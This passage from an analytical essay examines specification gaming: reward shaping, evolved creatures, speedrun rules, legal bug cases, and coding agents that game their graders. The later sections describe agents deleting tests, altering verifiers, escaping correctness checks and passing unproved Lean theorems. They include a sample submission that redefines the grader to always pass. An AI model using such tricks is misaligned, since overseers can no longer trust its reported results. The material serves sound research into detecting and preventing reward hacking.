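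OpenAI calls the reward "misspecified" and reports no fault in the game. The targets reappeared, presumably because the game's programmers wanted them to, and the boat scored points each time it hit one. Somebody could still find a bug in CoastRunners, but the looping can be explained without one, so the bug test does not class it as an exploit.

### The arithmetic of the lagoon

Suppose the course has 40 targets worth 10 points each and a race lasts 100 seconds. A boat that hits every target once and finishes scores 400. A boat that circles the lagoon every five seconds, hitting three targets each time, completes 20 circles and scores 600.

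Whether circling outscores racing depends on how quickly the targets reappear. The two strategies score the same at about 13.3 circles, or one every 7.5 seconds. If the targets took eight seconds to reappear, the boat would complete only 12 circles and score 360, less than it would by racing. The code would work with a delay of either five or eight seconds. Unless a design document gave the right delay, an investigator reading the code would have nothing to compare the program's value with.

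The boat comes close to meeting the second condition of the bug test. If the targets didn't reappear, the circling boat would score 30 points for its first circle and nothing after that. The reliance formula then gives (600 − 30) ÷ 600 = 0.95, about as high as for the controller that survived in a faulty imitation of Doom. The test doesn't count the looping as an exploit only because the reappearance of the targets isn't a bug.

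### A reward that a loop cannot collect

Reinforcement learning researchers already knew how to reward progress without paying for circles. The technique belongs to reward shaping, which means adding extra rewards along the way to help an agent learn a task whose real reward comes late. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which extra rewards are safe. The designer gives every state of the task a number, its potential, written Φ. For a move from state s to state s′, the extra reward is

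γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is the discount factor, a number up to 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Adding rewards of this form never changes which policy is best.

Suppose the potential in the invented race is 10 points for every fortieth of the course that the boat has covered, and γ is 1, so there is no discount. The lagoon is a quarter of the way round, where the potential is 100. In one circle the boat moves forward to 110, then to 120, then back to 100, so it earns 10, 10 and −20 points. The total is zero, whether the boat makes one circle or twenty.

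The same happens on any route, because each potential along the way is added once and subtracted once, leaving only the potentials at the two ends. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) gives the total for a route of T steps as γᵀΦ(end) − Φ(start). MDPs are Markov decision processes, the standard mathematical model of such tasks. With a discount, circling slightly reduces the total. If γ is 0.99 per second and a circle takes five seconds, one circle from the lagoon changes the total by 0.99⁵ × 100 − 100, or about −4.9 points.

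Points for hitting targets cannot have this form. After one circle the boat is back in the same place with the same targets standing, and only the clock and the score have changed. The boat has gained 30 points, so the potential of that state would have to be 30 higher than itself. Ng and colleagues also proved the converse, that any other kind of added reward may make a worse policy score best unless the designer knows more about the task.

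The guarantee has conditions. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, states the classical version for a potential that stays the same throughout training. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds that the potential must be zero in every state where the task ends. The second condition matters in a race with a time limit. Suppose that finishing earns 100 points and progress over the full course earns 400. One boat finishes half the time and otherwise breaks down on the start line, while another always covers nine tenths of the course and never finishes. On the finishing reward alone, the first averages 50 and the second 0. If the boats also keep their progress points when time runs out, the averages are 250 and 360, so the boat that never finishes scores higher. Setting the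 potential to zero at the end removes the progress points and restores the averages of 50 and 0.

Krakovna and colleagues describe the points for targets as a shaping reward that changed the best policy because it was not potential-based. This fits OpenAI's account only loosely. Shaping adds to a reward for the real goal, but the boat's whole reward seems to have been the game's score, which did not directly reward getting round the course. If the boat's only reward had been potential-based, circling the lagoon would have earned it nothing overall, but neither would anything else. The team would first have had to specify a reward for finishing the course.

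### Building the right thing

Engineers distinguish verification, which checks a product against its specification, from validation, which checks whether the product meets the need it was ordered for. A bridge built exactly to its drawings passes verification, but it fails validation if the drawings put it in the wrong place.

The bug test is a form of verification that compares code with rules. It cannot detect the error in the CoastRunners case, which is a mismatch between intent and specification. *Incident 65* in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, classifies the boat under "Specification", which covers behaviour that doesn't match what the designer truly wanted. The alternative category, "Robustness", covers systems that operate unsafely because of their environment or inputs.

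CoastRunners' developers may have made no mistake. They designed the score for human players, and it works because most of those players already want to win the race and treat the targets as a bonus. The mistake came when OpenAI used the score as the whole reward for an agent that had no other goal. Because the mistake was in the choice of reward, an investigator could read all of the game's code without finding it.

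### Other results with no bug behind them

Sims's early walkers, the tall creatures that fell over, are a similar case. Their score was their average speed over ten simulated seconds. A rigid tower that tips over with its foot gripping the floor moves its centre sideways by half its height, so over ten seconds a two-metre tower averages 0.1 metres per second and a ten-metre one averages 0.5, without using any muscles. Lehman and colleagues report that some creatures also somersaulted to extend the movement.

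The physics engine simulated all of this correctly, since real towers fall over too. The energy check that exposes many simulator bugs would find nothing wrong, because falling only converts potential energy into kinetic energy. Sims changed the trial and left the engine as it was. Before scoring began, he ran each creature without friction or muscle forces until its centre of mass was as low as it would go. Nothing pushes a falling tower sideways on a frictionless floor, so it collapses roughly on the spot and is already lying down when the ten seconds of scoring start.

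Peter Krcah's evolved creatures beat two scoring rules for jumping. In his first experiments, he scored each creature by the greatest height its centre of gravity reached. Most of the resulting creatures did jump. They were about 15 centimetres tall and rose about 7 centimetres off the ground. If such a creature carries its weight in the middle, its centre of gravity peaks at about 15 centimetres, and a motionless tower 30 centimetres tall scores just as well. Evolution sometimes produced towers that stood still. Krcah therefore switched to scoring the height reached by the block that started lowest, but somersaulting poles that kicked off and swung their feet into the air beat that rule too.

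Sims had used a slightly different rule for jumping, the height of whichever part is lowest at the time rather than the part that was lowest at the start. Under Sims's rule, a pole falling on its head scores next to nothing, because the head is now the lowest part. Even with this better measure, Sims got impossible jumps from creatures that triggered the error in his collision code. Krcah's engine was sound and only the measure was poor, so only Sims's jumpers count as exploits under the bug test, though neither set of creatures had learned to jump.

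A search for optical designs by Christian Gagné and his colleagues produced the lens more than 20 metres thick. The evolved system beat two families of designs that an earlier search, using a different method, had identified as probably the best available. The design broke no rule, because nobody had set a limit on thickness. Lehman and colleagues explain such cases by the knowledge that experts have but don't state. A professional lens designer would never think to forbid a lens that thick.

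A simulated robot arm is a closer parallel to the boat. *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation* (2017) describes training the arm to stack one Lego brick on another, with a small reward for grasping the first brick and a larger one for stacking it. During the design of these rewards, one agent grasped the brick but would not stack it, because letting go would have ended the grasping reward before the stacking reward began. Like the boat, the arm kept collecting reward for an intermediate step instead of completing the task.

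### Counting a bad reward as a bug

One could try to rescue the bug test by counting a badly chosen reward as a bug. The reward function is code too, and writers often describe its problems as faults. OpenAI calls the boat's reward "faulty" in its title. Ng and colleagues refer to well-known "bugs" in reward shaping, though they put the word in quotation marks. The IEEE definition of a defect covers bad specifications as well as bad code.

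The widened test catches the boat, along with the towers, the poles and the lens. It also removes an awkward question about the flipped Lego brick, which came from the same experiments as the arm that would not let go. The arm earned its grasping reward when the brick was at least 3 centimetres above the table, which, according to the list of rewards, "is only possible if the arm is holding the brick". One agent earned the reward by flipping the brick over instead. The paper attributes this to the code measuring height from "the wrong reference point on the brick", which Krakovna and colleagues identify as its bottom face.

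"Wrong reference point" could describe two errors. The programmer may have meant to measure from another point, but the code used the bottom face by mistake, which is an ordinary bug. Or the programmer may have chosen the bottom face deliberately and forgotten that a brick can turn over, which is the same kind of error as in the boat race. The programmer's intention affects the verdict under the ordinary bug test but not under the widened test, which counts both errors.

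But to call a reward badly chosen, someone has to say what it was for. OpenAI describes the goal of CoastRunners "as understood by most humans", and that understanding is in neither the code nor the score. Nobody seriously thinks the boat was racing, but people would disagree about whether the Q\*bert player that lured Coily off the pyramid was playing cleverly or cheating. The bug test was supposed to settle such cases from the code alone, which the widened test cannot do.

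Calling the boat's looping an exploit because its reward was badly chosen is also nearly circular. A badly chosen reward is one that rewards things that should not count as doing the task, and the definition of an exploit already uses the same words.

Reliance is also hard to measure. Every high score depends on the reward function, so the investigator has to ask how far the score would fall under a corrected one, and many corrections are possible. In the invented race, awarding points only for finishing takes the circling boat from 600 points to zero, a reliance of 1. Removing the reappearing targets leaves it with 30 points, a reliance of 0.95. Making them take eight seconds to return leaves it with 360, a reliance of 0.4, although that change is enough to make racing the better strategy. The right figure depends on which of these games the designer intended.

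A more modest fix works better. Before training, the team can write down what a successful run looks like, then check for it separately from the reward. For CoastRunners, it would have been enough to write that the boat crosses the finish line. The circling boat would have failed that requirement in every run, and anyone could have checked this without asking what OpenAI had wanted. The reward still wouldn't be a bug, but investigators would have part of the intent in writing. The fix helps only with requirements that someone thought to write down, so it would not have helped with the lens.

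### Whether the bug is ever the real problem

Widening the bug test treats a bad reward as one more kind of bug. Krakovna and colleagues take nearly the opposite view. Even when there is a bug, as with the walking robot that slid along the ground, they see the underlying problem as "a failure of abstraction", a false assumption about the simulator. They say most such assumptions concern details that never occurred to anyone, and they expect more of them as tasks grow too complex for a designer to consider every detail.

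The idea of a designer's false assumption fits both exploits that rely on bugs and those that don't. OpenAI assumed that a boat hitting many targets must be travelling round the course, Sims assumed that his creatures would move slowly enough for Euler integration, and the published list of Lego rewards includes the false assumption behind them. Krakovna and colleagues also apply the idea to an imagined AI system that optimises traffic, whose designers assume that the real-world routing software has no bugs or security holes.

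Asking which assumption was false helps with cases that the division into bad rewards and bad code handles poorly. Charles Ofria, who studies evolving computer programs, wanted to hold their replication rate constant while he studied something else. Whenever a mutation occurred, he measured the mutant in an isolated test environment and eliminated it if it replicated faster than its parent. Replication rates still rose. The test environment always supplied the same inputs, and programs had evolved that stopped replicating when they received them. Ofria then gave the test the same random inputs as the main environment, and programs evolved that used their faster methods only some of the time. A program that did so half the time had an even chance of passing. He finally succeeded by tracking replication rates along each line of descent. His code had correctly eliminated the mutants that replicated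 faster than their parents in the test, but he had wrongly assumed that programs would behave the same way outside it.

The search for low-energy arrangements of carbon shows how people argue when they don't agree on what went wrong. The physicists asked why the algorithm had violated the laws of physics by putting every atom at the same point. The other side asked why the physics model had not caught that case. The physicists patched the model, but the next search found a result that broke a different physical law, and the physicists ended the collaboration. The trouble seems better described as an assumption that neither side had stated than as what either side complained about.

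Tracing exploits to someone's false assumption explains their origin more convincingly than the bug test does, but it is less useful to someone who has to repair one. If Sims had responded to the falling towers with a better integration method, he would have simulated their fall slightly more accurately without preventing it. Letting the twitching swimmers settle before the trial would only have delayed the twitching. Both exploits involved a false assumption, but knowing that wouldn't have shown him which part of the experiment to change.

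OpenAI's proposals for CoastRunners follow the same division. They include letting the agent imitate human players, having people judge its runs, and training it on many games so that it learns a common-sense idea of what a race is for. These all give the agent information about what people want, and none changes the game. These methods can also fail without any faulty code. Krakovna and colleagues describe a simulated hand that was trained on human judgements and learned to hover between the camera and an object so that it appeared to be grasping the object.

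The distinction also affects which other results are in doubt. A fault in an engine can distort every experiment that uses it, whatever the reward, which is why the errors in the MuJoCo walkers troubled so many people at once. A bad reward affects only the results of agents trained or ranked on it, so the CoastRunners score is no reason to doubt a boat that a different team trained to finish the course.

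The two kinds of exploit would have different results outside the computer. If someone built one of Sims's towers, it would fall over and cover some ground, just as the simulation predicted, and a real arm could flip a real brick. But a real twitching swimmer would get no free energy from the water. Krakovna and colleagues make the same distinction in their list of open problems, which separates capturing a human idea of the task in a reward, where the boat belongs, from avoiding mistaken assumptions about the domain, where the sliding robot belongs.

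## Who rules on what is a bug

When a case can't be settled from the code, a person has to decide whether it is a bug. Game programmers, experimenters, players and judges have all ruled on odd behaviour, usually after it happened and with very different kinds of authority.

### The programmer

The original programmer seems the obvious person to ask whether something is a bug, since nobody else knows as well what the code was meant to do, but that programmer may not know a ported version. The BBC's *AI finds novel way to beat classic Q\*bert Atari video game* reports comments on the game's blinking platforms from Warren Davis, who wrote the arcade version. He said that it "certainly doesn't look right" but doubted that the arcade version would behave the same way. He also said that he did not know the ported code.

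The evolved player used Dave Hampton's cartridge version, so Davis had no special knowledge of the faulty code, but he did know how Q\*bert was supposed to look. That makes him a good judge if the arcade game is the standard and the cartridge is a copy of it. If the standard is what the cartridge's programmer intended, Hampton was the person to ask, but the BBC does not quote him. Lehman and colleagues remark that even the game's original developers were unaware of the bug, but add that those developers had made a different version. The developers therefore had no particular reason to know the cartridge's bugs.

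### The experimenter

Karl Sims wrote his simulator, chose the tasks and judged the results, so nobody could overrule him. The literary scholar N. Katherine Hayles, in *The Power of Simulation*, treats his repairs as evidence of what he wanted. Some of his creatures grew paddles and moved by hitting themselves with them, which worked because of a bug in how the simulated physics handled momentum. Others, bred to compete for a cube, grew very tall and won by falling on it before their opponents could reach it. Sims then made taller creatures start further back. If such a rule moves a creature back by its full height, falling forward only just brings it to the normal starting line, so it gains nothing from being tall.

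Only the creatures with paddles relied on a bug, but Sims objected to both kinds. Hayles quotes him as wanting to encourage "interesting" results and prevent "inelegant" ones, so his objections rested on taste as well as physics.

Hayles argues that a designer's intentions are implicit in the scoring formula and "become explicit when he intervenes". On this view, an investigator can read the patches to an experiment as the designer's rulings on what counts as a bug. These rulings will be incomplete, because experimenters can only rule on what they notice. Sims may have left some creatures alone because he never looked at them closely.

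Hayles also warns against treating the creator as "the court of last resort", because such a simulation is meant to let the creatures find solutions he had not thought of. An experimenter who prohibited everything unexpected would have rejected the robot that walked on its elbows.

Sims could decide alone what counted as a bug, but William Punch shared that decision with the physicists he worked with. They were looking for a new low-energy structure similar to the buckyball, a hollow cage of carbon atoms. The physicists supplied an energy model that they trusted, and Punch's team supplied the search, which put the atoms at a single point. Neither side seems to have claimed that this was a real form of carbon. They agreed that it should not count, but each blamed the other for not preventing it.

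Punch co-wrote the collection that tells this story, so the physicists might describe it differently. They still had the final say, because they could leave, and they did so after the second impossible result. That result might have been routine if the two sides had agreed beforehand to follow every such result with another patch and another search.

Sometimes an outside expert rules on what is a bug, like the one who dismissed the evolved geological layouts. That expert did not need to read any code, but only someone with similar experience could check the ruling.

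### One run, two purposes

Chrabaszcz and colleagues attribute the blinking platforms to an "in-game bug" but still count the score, and they list finding bugs that allow "unprecedented high scores" among their contributions. Under the one-way bug test, the score comes from an exploit and should not count as playing the game. Chrabaszcz and colleagues don't defend counting it, but Krakovna and colleagues make an argument that would support doing so.

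Krakovna and colleagues argue that whether using a loophole is a problem depends on the purpose of the work. When researchers develop learning algorithms, they want an agent that achieves whatever objective it is given. They use Atari games, for example, to see whether an algorithm can solve difficult tasks. Krakovna and colleagues consider it unimportant in this context whether the agent used a loophole, and even call specification gaming a good sign. When the purpose is to build agents that achieve what people want, they consider the same behaviour a problem and blame it on the task specification, not the algorithm.

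The Q\*bert player's million points should count for someone asking which algorithm can push the score higher, but not for someone who wants a program that plays Q\*bert. The code, the bug and the reliance on it are the same in both cases, and only the purpose differs.

Algorithms can also rank in opposite orders for the two purposes. Krakovna and colleagues point out that when a specification is slightly wrong, a very good algorithm may find an intricate solution far from the intended one, while a poorer algorithm may miss it and end up closer to what the designer wanted. They conclude that specifying a task correctly can become more important as algorithms improve.

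The argument for ignoring loopholes works as long as the claim is only about the score in question. But researchers usually also want a benchmark to show how an algorithm will do on tasks they haven't tried, and a bug that turned up in one of three training runs is little evidence of that. One bug can also dominate a benchmark. If Chrabaszcz and colleagues had averaged the raw scores of their best runs over all eight games, Q\*bert would have supplied about 95% of the total. They avoided this by comparing the algorithms game by game.

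The purpose can matter just as much when there is no faulty software. Adrian Thompson evolved the connections of a reconfigurable chip so that it could tell a high-frequency signal from a lower one. After 5,000 generations it did this perfectly, but only at the temperature of his laboratory and by using manufacturing quirks of that particular chip. Disabling parts that were not connected to the main circuit made it perform worse, apparently because they had been affecting it electromagnetically. Lehman and colleagues count the circuit as a valid solution, which is reasonable for research into what evolution can do with real hardware, but a manufacturer who wanted thousands of identical chips would have to reject it.

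### Speedrunners and their categories

MIT Technology Review's *AI can beat us at games—but sometimes, that's by cheating* (2018), a short item on the Q\*bert result, suggested that people may need to limit the strategies AIs can use. Speedrunners, who try to finish games as fast as possible, already set such limits through leaderboards for each game, with written rules and moderators.

Speed Demos Archive's *What is a speedrun?* distinguishes implicit constraints, which come from the game's program, from explicit ones, which players add. For example, the program makes a character who falls into a pit die, which is an implicit constraint. A ban on glitches is explicit, because the program doesn't stop a runner from using them. Runs with no added constraints go in the "any%" category, and other categories include "glitchless" and "100%".

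With separate speedrunning categories, nobody has to decide whether a trick is legitimate in general. A run that uses a bug can hold the any% record while a slower run holds the glitchless one. Chrabaszcz and colleagues could similarly have reported two Q\*bert scores, one from games with the blinking platforms and one from games without them.

Someone still has to decide what counts as a glitch. In the forum thread *Same run in different categories?*, a runner says that "glitchless" is more arbitrary than "no out of bounds", a category that forbids leaving the normal playing area. Animation cancels, which cut a character's movement short, are technically glitches, but communities usually frown on banning them because they can happen by accident. That reason concerns fair enforcement, not whether the code is faulty. The advice in the thread is to discuss doubtful techniques and keep a concrete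 list, which will probably change.

The resulting lists can look odd. Mytherium's *Glitchless FULL RULES* sets out rules that players of the action game NieR: Automata agreed on in discussion. The category is nicknamed "lessGlitch", and its allowed techniques include one called the "Skype Glitch".

Rulings can also change. *Updates to NMG and Glitchless* announces that a Metroid leaderboard will allow the Water Space Jump technique in all its glitchless categories. The staff discussed it with the community and decided it was "not a glitch, but instead an intended mechanic that can be exploited". The staff don't control the game's code, so the ruling changed because they revised their view of what the developers had intended.

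The staff also considered the purpose of their categories. They wanted to keep NMG ("no major glitches") suitable as an introduction for new runners. This was one of their main concerns about another technique, Short Boost, though in the end they allowed it there.

These rules can also apply to AI players. The Linesight project uses reinforcement learning to train an AI to play the racing game Trackmania Nations Forever. Its developers report that the AI beat ten of twelve world records in the game's official campaign. They class all of its runs as tool-assisted and tell users not to submit them to the official leaderboards. The rule applies whether or not the car exploits a bug, because it depends on who or what was driving.

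### The video-poker case

John Kane found a bug in Game King video-poker machines, and he and Andre Nestor used it to win hundreds of thousands of dollars from casinos in Nevada and Pennsylvania, which led to a criminal case. The Laboratorium's *Computer Crime Law Goes to the Casino* (2013) describes the method. In one example, Kane won $820 while playing at the $1 level. He switched to another game on the same machine, played until he won something there, put in more money and raised the level to $10. When he went back to the first game, the old win was still on the screen, and the machine paid it again at the new level, as $8,200.

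Federal prosecutors charged both men with conspiracy to commit wire fraud and with exceeding their authorised access to a computer, an offence under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. In October 2012 a magistrate judge recommended dismissing the computer charges. The judge compared the software to a dealer who enforces the rules at a card table and reasoned that it should have blocked any play that broke them. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Magistrate Judge Concludes That Fraud Scheme Using Video Poker Machine Falls Outside* (2012), a post by the law professor Orin Kerr, quotes this reasoning at length. Kerr tentatively agreed with the outcome but objected that if the software sets the limits of authorisation, anything it lets a person do is authorised, and nobody could ever break this law.

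No court decided whether using the bug was a crime. According to Proskauer's *No Expansion of CFAA Liability for Monetary Exploit of Software Bug* (2013), the government dropped the computer charges in the spring of 2013 and the rest that November. Pennsylvania authorities had dropped more than 600 local charges against Nestor in 2011. TribLive's *How 2 video poker players hit casinos for $500,000 plus* reports that the casino there recovered almost $480,000.

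In the Laboratorium post, law professor James Grimmelmann compares the case with Kennison v. Daire, an Australian case. Kennison had closed his bank account but kept his card, and used it to withdraw 200 Australian dollars from a cash machine that was offline. The bank had programmed its machines, when offline, to pay up to that amount to anyone with a card and the correct PIN. Kennison argued that the bank had therefore consented. The High Court of Australia rejected this argument, and he lost.

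The bug test would give the opposite of the legal outcome in both cases. Kane's jackpots relied on programming errors, so they would count as exploits, but the prosecution collapsed. Kennison was convicted of larceny for a withdrawal that relied on no bug, since the cash machine did what the bank had programmed it to do.

Grimmelmann concludes that the difference between a bug and a feature "is a social fact, not a technical one". He does not think the manufacturer's repair settles the matter. IGT, which made the machines, released a patch once it understood the trick, but a company can regret a way of playing without having forbidden it. Casinos also regret letting card counters play blackjack, yet counting cards is legal unless the player uses a device.

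A more recent case also depended partly on the lack of written rules. A jury had convicted Avraham Eisenberg of fraud and manipulation for taking $110 million from Mango Markets, a cryptocurrency platform that runs on automated contracts. A federal judge vacated those convictions in May 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Crypto Trader’s Convictions Vacated in Mango Markets Fraud Case* (2025). One reason, according to Venable's *Venue Fatal in Crypto Fraud Case* (2025), was that the platform had "no rules, instructions, or prohibitions about borrowing", which weakened the claim that he had deceived it.

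Courts care about advance warning because they punish people. Rejecting an optimiser's result doesn't punish it, so a researcher can do so under a rule made up after the fact without being unfair to it. The risk is to readers, who can't tell whether the researcher would have accepted the same trick from a method they preferred.

### Deciding before training

A research team could borrow from the rules of RoboCup's 3D simulation league (RoboCup, 2026), in which teams of seven simulated robots play football. The league moved to a simulator based on MuJoCo in 2026. Teams must play by "a fair and common-sense understanding of soccer", and the rules ban "unnatural behaviors that exploit weaknesses of the simulation". The organisers therefore don't have to prove that a weakness is a bug. They also count the destructive disruption of an opponent's program as unfair play, so the tic-tac-toe player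 that crashed its opponents would probably be disqualified.

Under the rules, a referee uses common sense to decide doubtful situations during a match, and the Organizing Committee makes the final decision. Teams that are unsure about a method should ask the committee before the tournament. The rulebook lists what changed in each version, and its complete history is public. After the competition, the committee publishes the match logs and the teams' programs, so outsiders can examine the behaviour that led to a ruling.

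Some rules set precise numbers. A robot is holding the ball if the ball is within 0.2 metres and no opponent is closer, and an outfield player may hold it for at most five seconds. The count resets after the player has gone half a second without holding the ball. A learning program might discover that it can hold the ball for 4.9 seconds, let it go for half a second and start again. This would comply with the numeric limits, so the committee would need the general rule about fair play to stop it. The general rule has a drawback too, since it lets the committee decide during a tournament that a strategy nobody had mentioned is unfair.

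The rules of another of the organisation's leagues, RoboCup (2016), ask teams not to look for gaps in the rules and to report any they find. An optimiser can't follow the first request, but the people who train it can report the gaps it finds.

A research team could write down its own version of these rules before training begins. It should name the purpose of the score, the standard for the code and the person who will judge doubtful cases. For the Q\*bert experiment, the statement might take either of these forms:

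| | Comparing algorithms | Building a Q\*bert player |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Find out which algorithm raises the score further | Get a program that plays the game well |
| Standard | The cartridge on an original console | The game's rules, under which a finished level ends |
| Judge | Someone outside both teams | An experienced player who has not seen the scores |
| Points from the blinking platforms | Count, with a note about the bug | Do not count |
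| Points from an emulator fault | Do not count | Do not count |

The judge should know the game but not which algorithm produced the run. Chrabaszcz and colleagues ruled on their own algorithm's score, and IGT ruled on a fault in its own product. Both may have been right, but both had something to gain from the ruling. The statement should also say how much reliance on a bug the team will accept. Otherwise the judge will have to choose a threshold after seeing which result each threshold would favour.

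No statement can cover every case, and Sims could hardly have ruled out falling towers before he saw one. When something new turns up, the team should record what happened, what rule it added, when, and who decided. It should then apply the new rule to every method, including those already scored, and keep the old scores with the version of the rules that produced them. Readers can then check whether the changes affected all the methods or mostly lowered the scores of one rival method.

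## Applying the test to AI agents that write software

When an AI agent writes software, its environment, including the grader, is ordinary software too. The investigator still has to show that a particular fault let a particular answer pass, and many bad answers pass without any fault in the code.

### GenProg

GenProg, which evolved repairs for faulty programs, ran into this problem early. Its fitness function was the number of human-written tests a candidate passed. MIT Lincoln Labs gave it a program that sometimes failed to sort a list of numbers, with tests that checked whether the output was in order. GenProg made the program always return an empty list, which passed because an empty list is never out of order. In another project, the researchers capped the processor time a candidate could use, to stop runaway calculations. GenProg produced programs that slept forever, because sleeping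 did not count towards the cap.

Lehman and colleagues blame tests that people wrote with human programmers in mind. A person asked to repair a sorting program would not think of throwing the numbers away, so nobody tested for it. The GenProg variant that deleted the files of expected answers is harder to classify. The variant deleted them itself, but a grader that cannot find the expected answers should stop, so giving full marks looks like a bug.

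### Three ways for an empty list to pass

Suppose an agent has to write a function called `sort` and submits this:

```python
def sort(numbers):
    return []
```

The submission is useless, but it can still pass. In the first situation, the grader has a bug:

```python
def grade(sort):
    answer = sort([3, 1, 2])
    expected = [1, 2, 3]
    return all(a == b for a, b in zip(answer, expected))
```

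The programmer wanted to compare the two lists, but `zip` pairs up their items and stops when the shorter list runs out. An empty answer produces no pairs, and Python's `all` returns true when there is nothing to check. If the last line is changed to `return answer == expected`, the empty list fails. The submission relied entirely on the bug, so the bug test classifies it as an exploit.

In the second situation, the grader works but tests too little:

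```python
def grade(sort):
    answer = sort([3, 1, 2])
    return all(a <= b for a, b in zip(answer, answer[1:]))
```

This code checks that the output is in order by comparing each number with its neighbour, which is all the programmer set out to check. The empty list passes, as it did for GenProg. Rejecting it requires another rule, that the output must contain the same numbers as the input.

In the third situation, the agent changes the grader:

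```python
# The grader, which runs first
def grade(sort):
    return sort([3, 1, 2]) == [1, 2, 3]

# The submission, which runs second in the same program
def sort(numbers):
    return []

def grade(sort):
    return True
```

In Python, a later definition replaces an earlier one with the same name, so the environment calls the agent's version of `grade` instead of the original, which was correct. Arguably, the real bug was letting the submission run where it could replace the grader, but that depends on a rule about what submissions may modify, which the team may never have written down. It is also unclear under the bug test whether a fault introduced by the solution counts as a bug in the environment, so the test clearly catches only the first situation.

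*Steering RL Training* deliberately builds a loophole like the one in the third example, and describes it as similar to mistakes that researchers could make. A solution counts as reward hacking if it passes the evaluation function that the model defined but fails the full set of true tests. This is a good check for tampering in general, because the investigator regrades the answer with a clean copy of the grader that the agent never had access to, and does not have to decide whether anything was a bug.

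Real agents use all of these routes. *Hungry hungry reward hackers and how we catch them* describes GSO, a benchmark in which models must make code run faster. Some models exploited the evaluation infrastructure, some fitted their code to the particular tests, and some removed features to fake a gain in speed. According to *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (2026), agents also delete failing tests or alter the verifier while it runs. It cites a finding that OpenAI's o3 model hacked its reward in 30.4% of runs on the RE-Bench benchmark. Benchmark maintainers usually respond by patching only the affected grader, and the same kinds of exploit then turn up in other tasks.

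### GPU programs that skipped the correctness check

In February 2025, Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, a system that used a language model to turn ordinary machine learning code into CUDA kernels, which are small programs that run on Nvidia's graphics processors. It then used evolution to make the kernels faster. The company claimed speed-ups of 10 to 100 times, but outside analysts could not confirm them. *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025) quotes a later statement that the system had found "a memory exploit in the evaluation code" that let it avoid the correctness check in a number of cases.

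This is the clearest recent example of a faulty grader. A fast kernel is useless if its answer is wrong, but the fastest possible kernel does no work, so an optimiser can gain speed by escaping the correctness check. Sakana AI's admission is credible because it damaged the company's own claim. However, the quoted statement does not include the number of affected kernels, so nobody can work out from it how much of the claimed speed-up depended on the bug. The company said it had since made the evaluation code more robust.

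The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* describes how a kernel that did nothing could pass KernelBench, a benchmark for kernels written by language models. The evaluation code read a kernel's output from reused memory. If that memory still held the correct answer from an earlier calculation, the kernel appeared to have computed it.

The lab also lists two shortcuts that involve no such fault. A model may call ready-made library functions instead of writing a kernel, or write a kernel and never call it. The output is correct in both cases, so the correctness check works as it should, but the grader doesn't enforce the rule that the model must write and use its own kernel.

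The company Wafer reports a more recent case in which the fault is hard to place. A kernel written by a language model requested more shared memory than the hardware allowed. Version 6.4 of ROCm, the software that runs programs on AMD's graphics processors, accepted the request without reporting an error, and the kernel read whatever was at the extra addresses. Version 7 rejects such requests. The kernel was faulty, but that alone does not make it an exploit, because the bug test concerns faults in the environment. The verdict depends on whether version 6.4's failure to reject the request counts as a bug.

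Wafer added a check that rejects a kernel if its output varies at all between runs, since the stray memory changes each time. This catches the bad kernel under both versions. It might also reject some good ones, because a parallel program that adds numbers in a varying order can get a different last digit on each run.

### Proofs that the kernel never checked

Mathematical proof should be the easiest place to apply the bug test, because the rules are exact. Lean is a language for writing theorems and proofs that a computer can check, and a small trusted program called the kernel does the final checking. During reinforcement learning, DeepSeek's proof-writing models received a reward of 1 for each proof that Lean accepted and 0 otherwise.

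In *DeepSeek-Prover-V2*, Ren, Shao and colleagues (2025) tested two models, with 671 billion and 7 billion parameters. They reported that the smaller model unexpectedly solved 13 problems that the larger one had not solved in PutnamBench, a collection of university competition problems. This raised the models' combined total from 49 to 62 out of 658. The smaller model often used Lean's functions for cardinal numbers, which measure the sizes of sets, and the researchers presented this as a skill it had discovered through reinforcement learning.

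The small model could write out its reasoning before the proof or go straight to the proof. Reasoning first raised its best score on miniF2F, a benchmark of mostly school-level problems, from 75.0% to 82.0%. On the harder PutnamBench, it reduced the number of solved problems from 23 to 11. This reversal was a warning sign that the PutnamBench result needed closer checking.

*LeanTree* (2025) reports that two of the PutnamBench proofs are incorrect because they use a command called `apply?`. This command searches Lean's library for theorems that might help. If it stays in a finished proof, it has the same effect as `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for a missing step. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, explain why Lean did not complain:

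1. The proof reaches a step it cannot justify and calls `apply?`, which fills the gap with a hidden placeholder and logs no error.
2. Normally, Lean would later warn that the theorem uses `sorry`.
3. The functions for cardinal numbers cause a separate error involving universe levels, the labels Lean uses to keep types of different sizes apart.
4. Because of this error, Lean stops before it adds the theorem to its records. It never reaches the point where it would issue the warning, and it reports no errors.

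The kernel never received the theorem. Ren and colleagues used Lean 4.9.0, and Lean's developers fixed the bug in version 4.20.0. Nobody wants a proof checker to pass an unproved theorem, so the case meets the first condition of the bug test by almost any standard.

The second condition clearly holds for the individual proofs, but the effect on the total score is uncertain. Ammanamanchi and colleagues count at least three affected proofs, one from miniF2F and two from PutnamBench. If the two PutnamBench proofs are among the small model's 23 solutions and the other 21 are sound, the reliance formula gives 2 ÷ 23, or about 0.09. If all 13 of the surprising solutions are unsound, it gives 13 ÷ 23, or about 0.57. *LeanTree* suggests that the small model may have learned to exploit `apply?` while the large one did not. This would explain the surprising solutions, but only checking all 23 proofs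 could settle the figure.

*Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (2026) describes the same failure with `apply?` in another proof by the small DeepSeek model, for a problem from the 1997 Putnam competition. The proof tried several automatic methods and fell back on `apply?` when they failed. It passed a server that scans proofs for the word `sorry`. But when the auditors had Lean list the axioms the proof depended on, the list included `sorryAx`, the axiom behind `sorry`.

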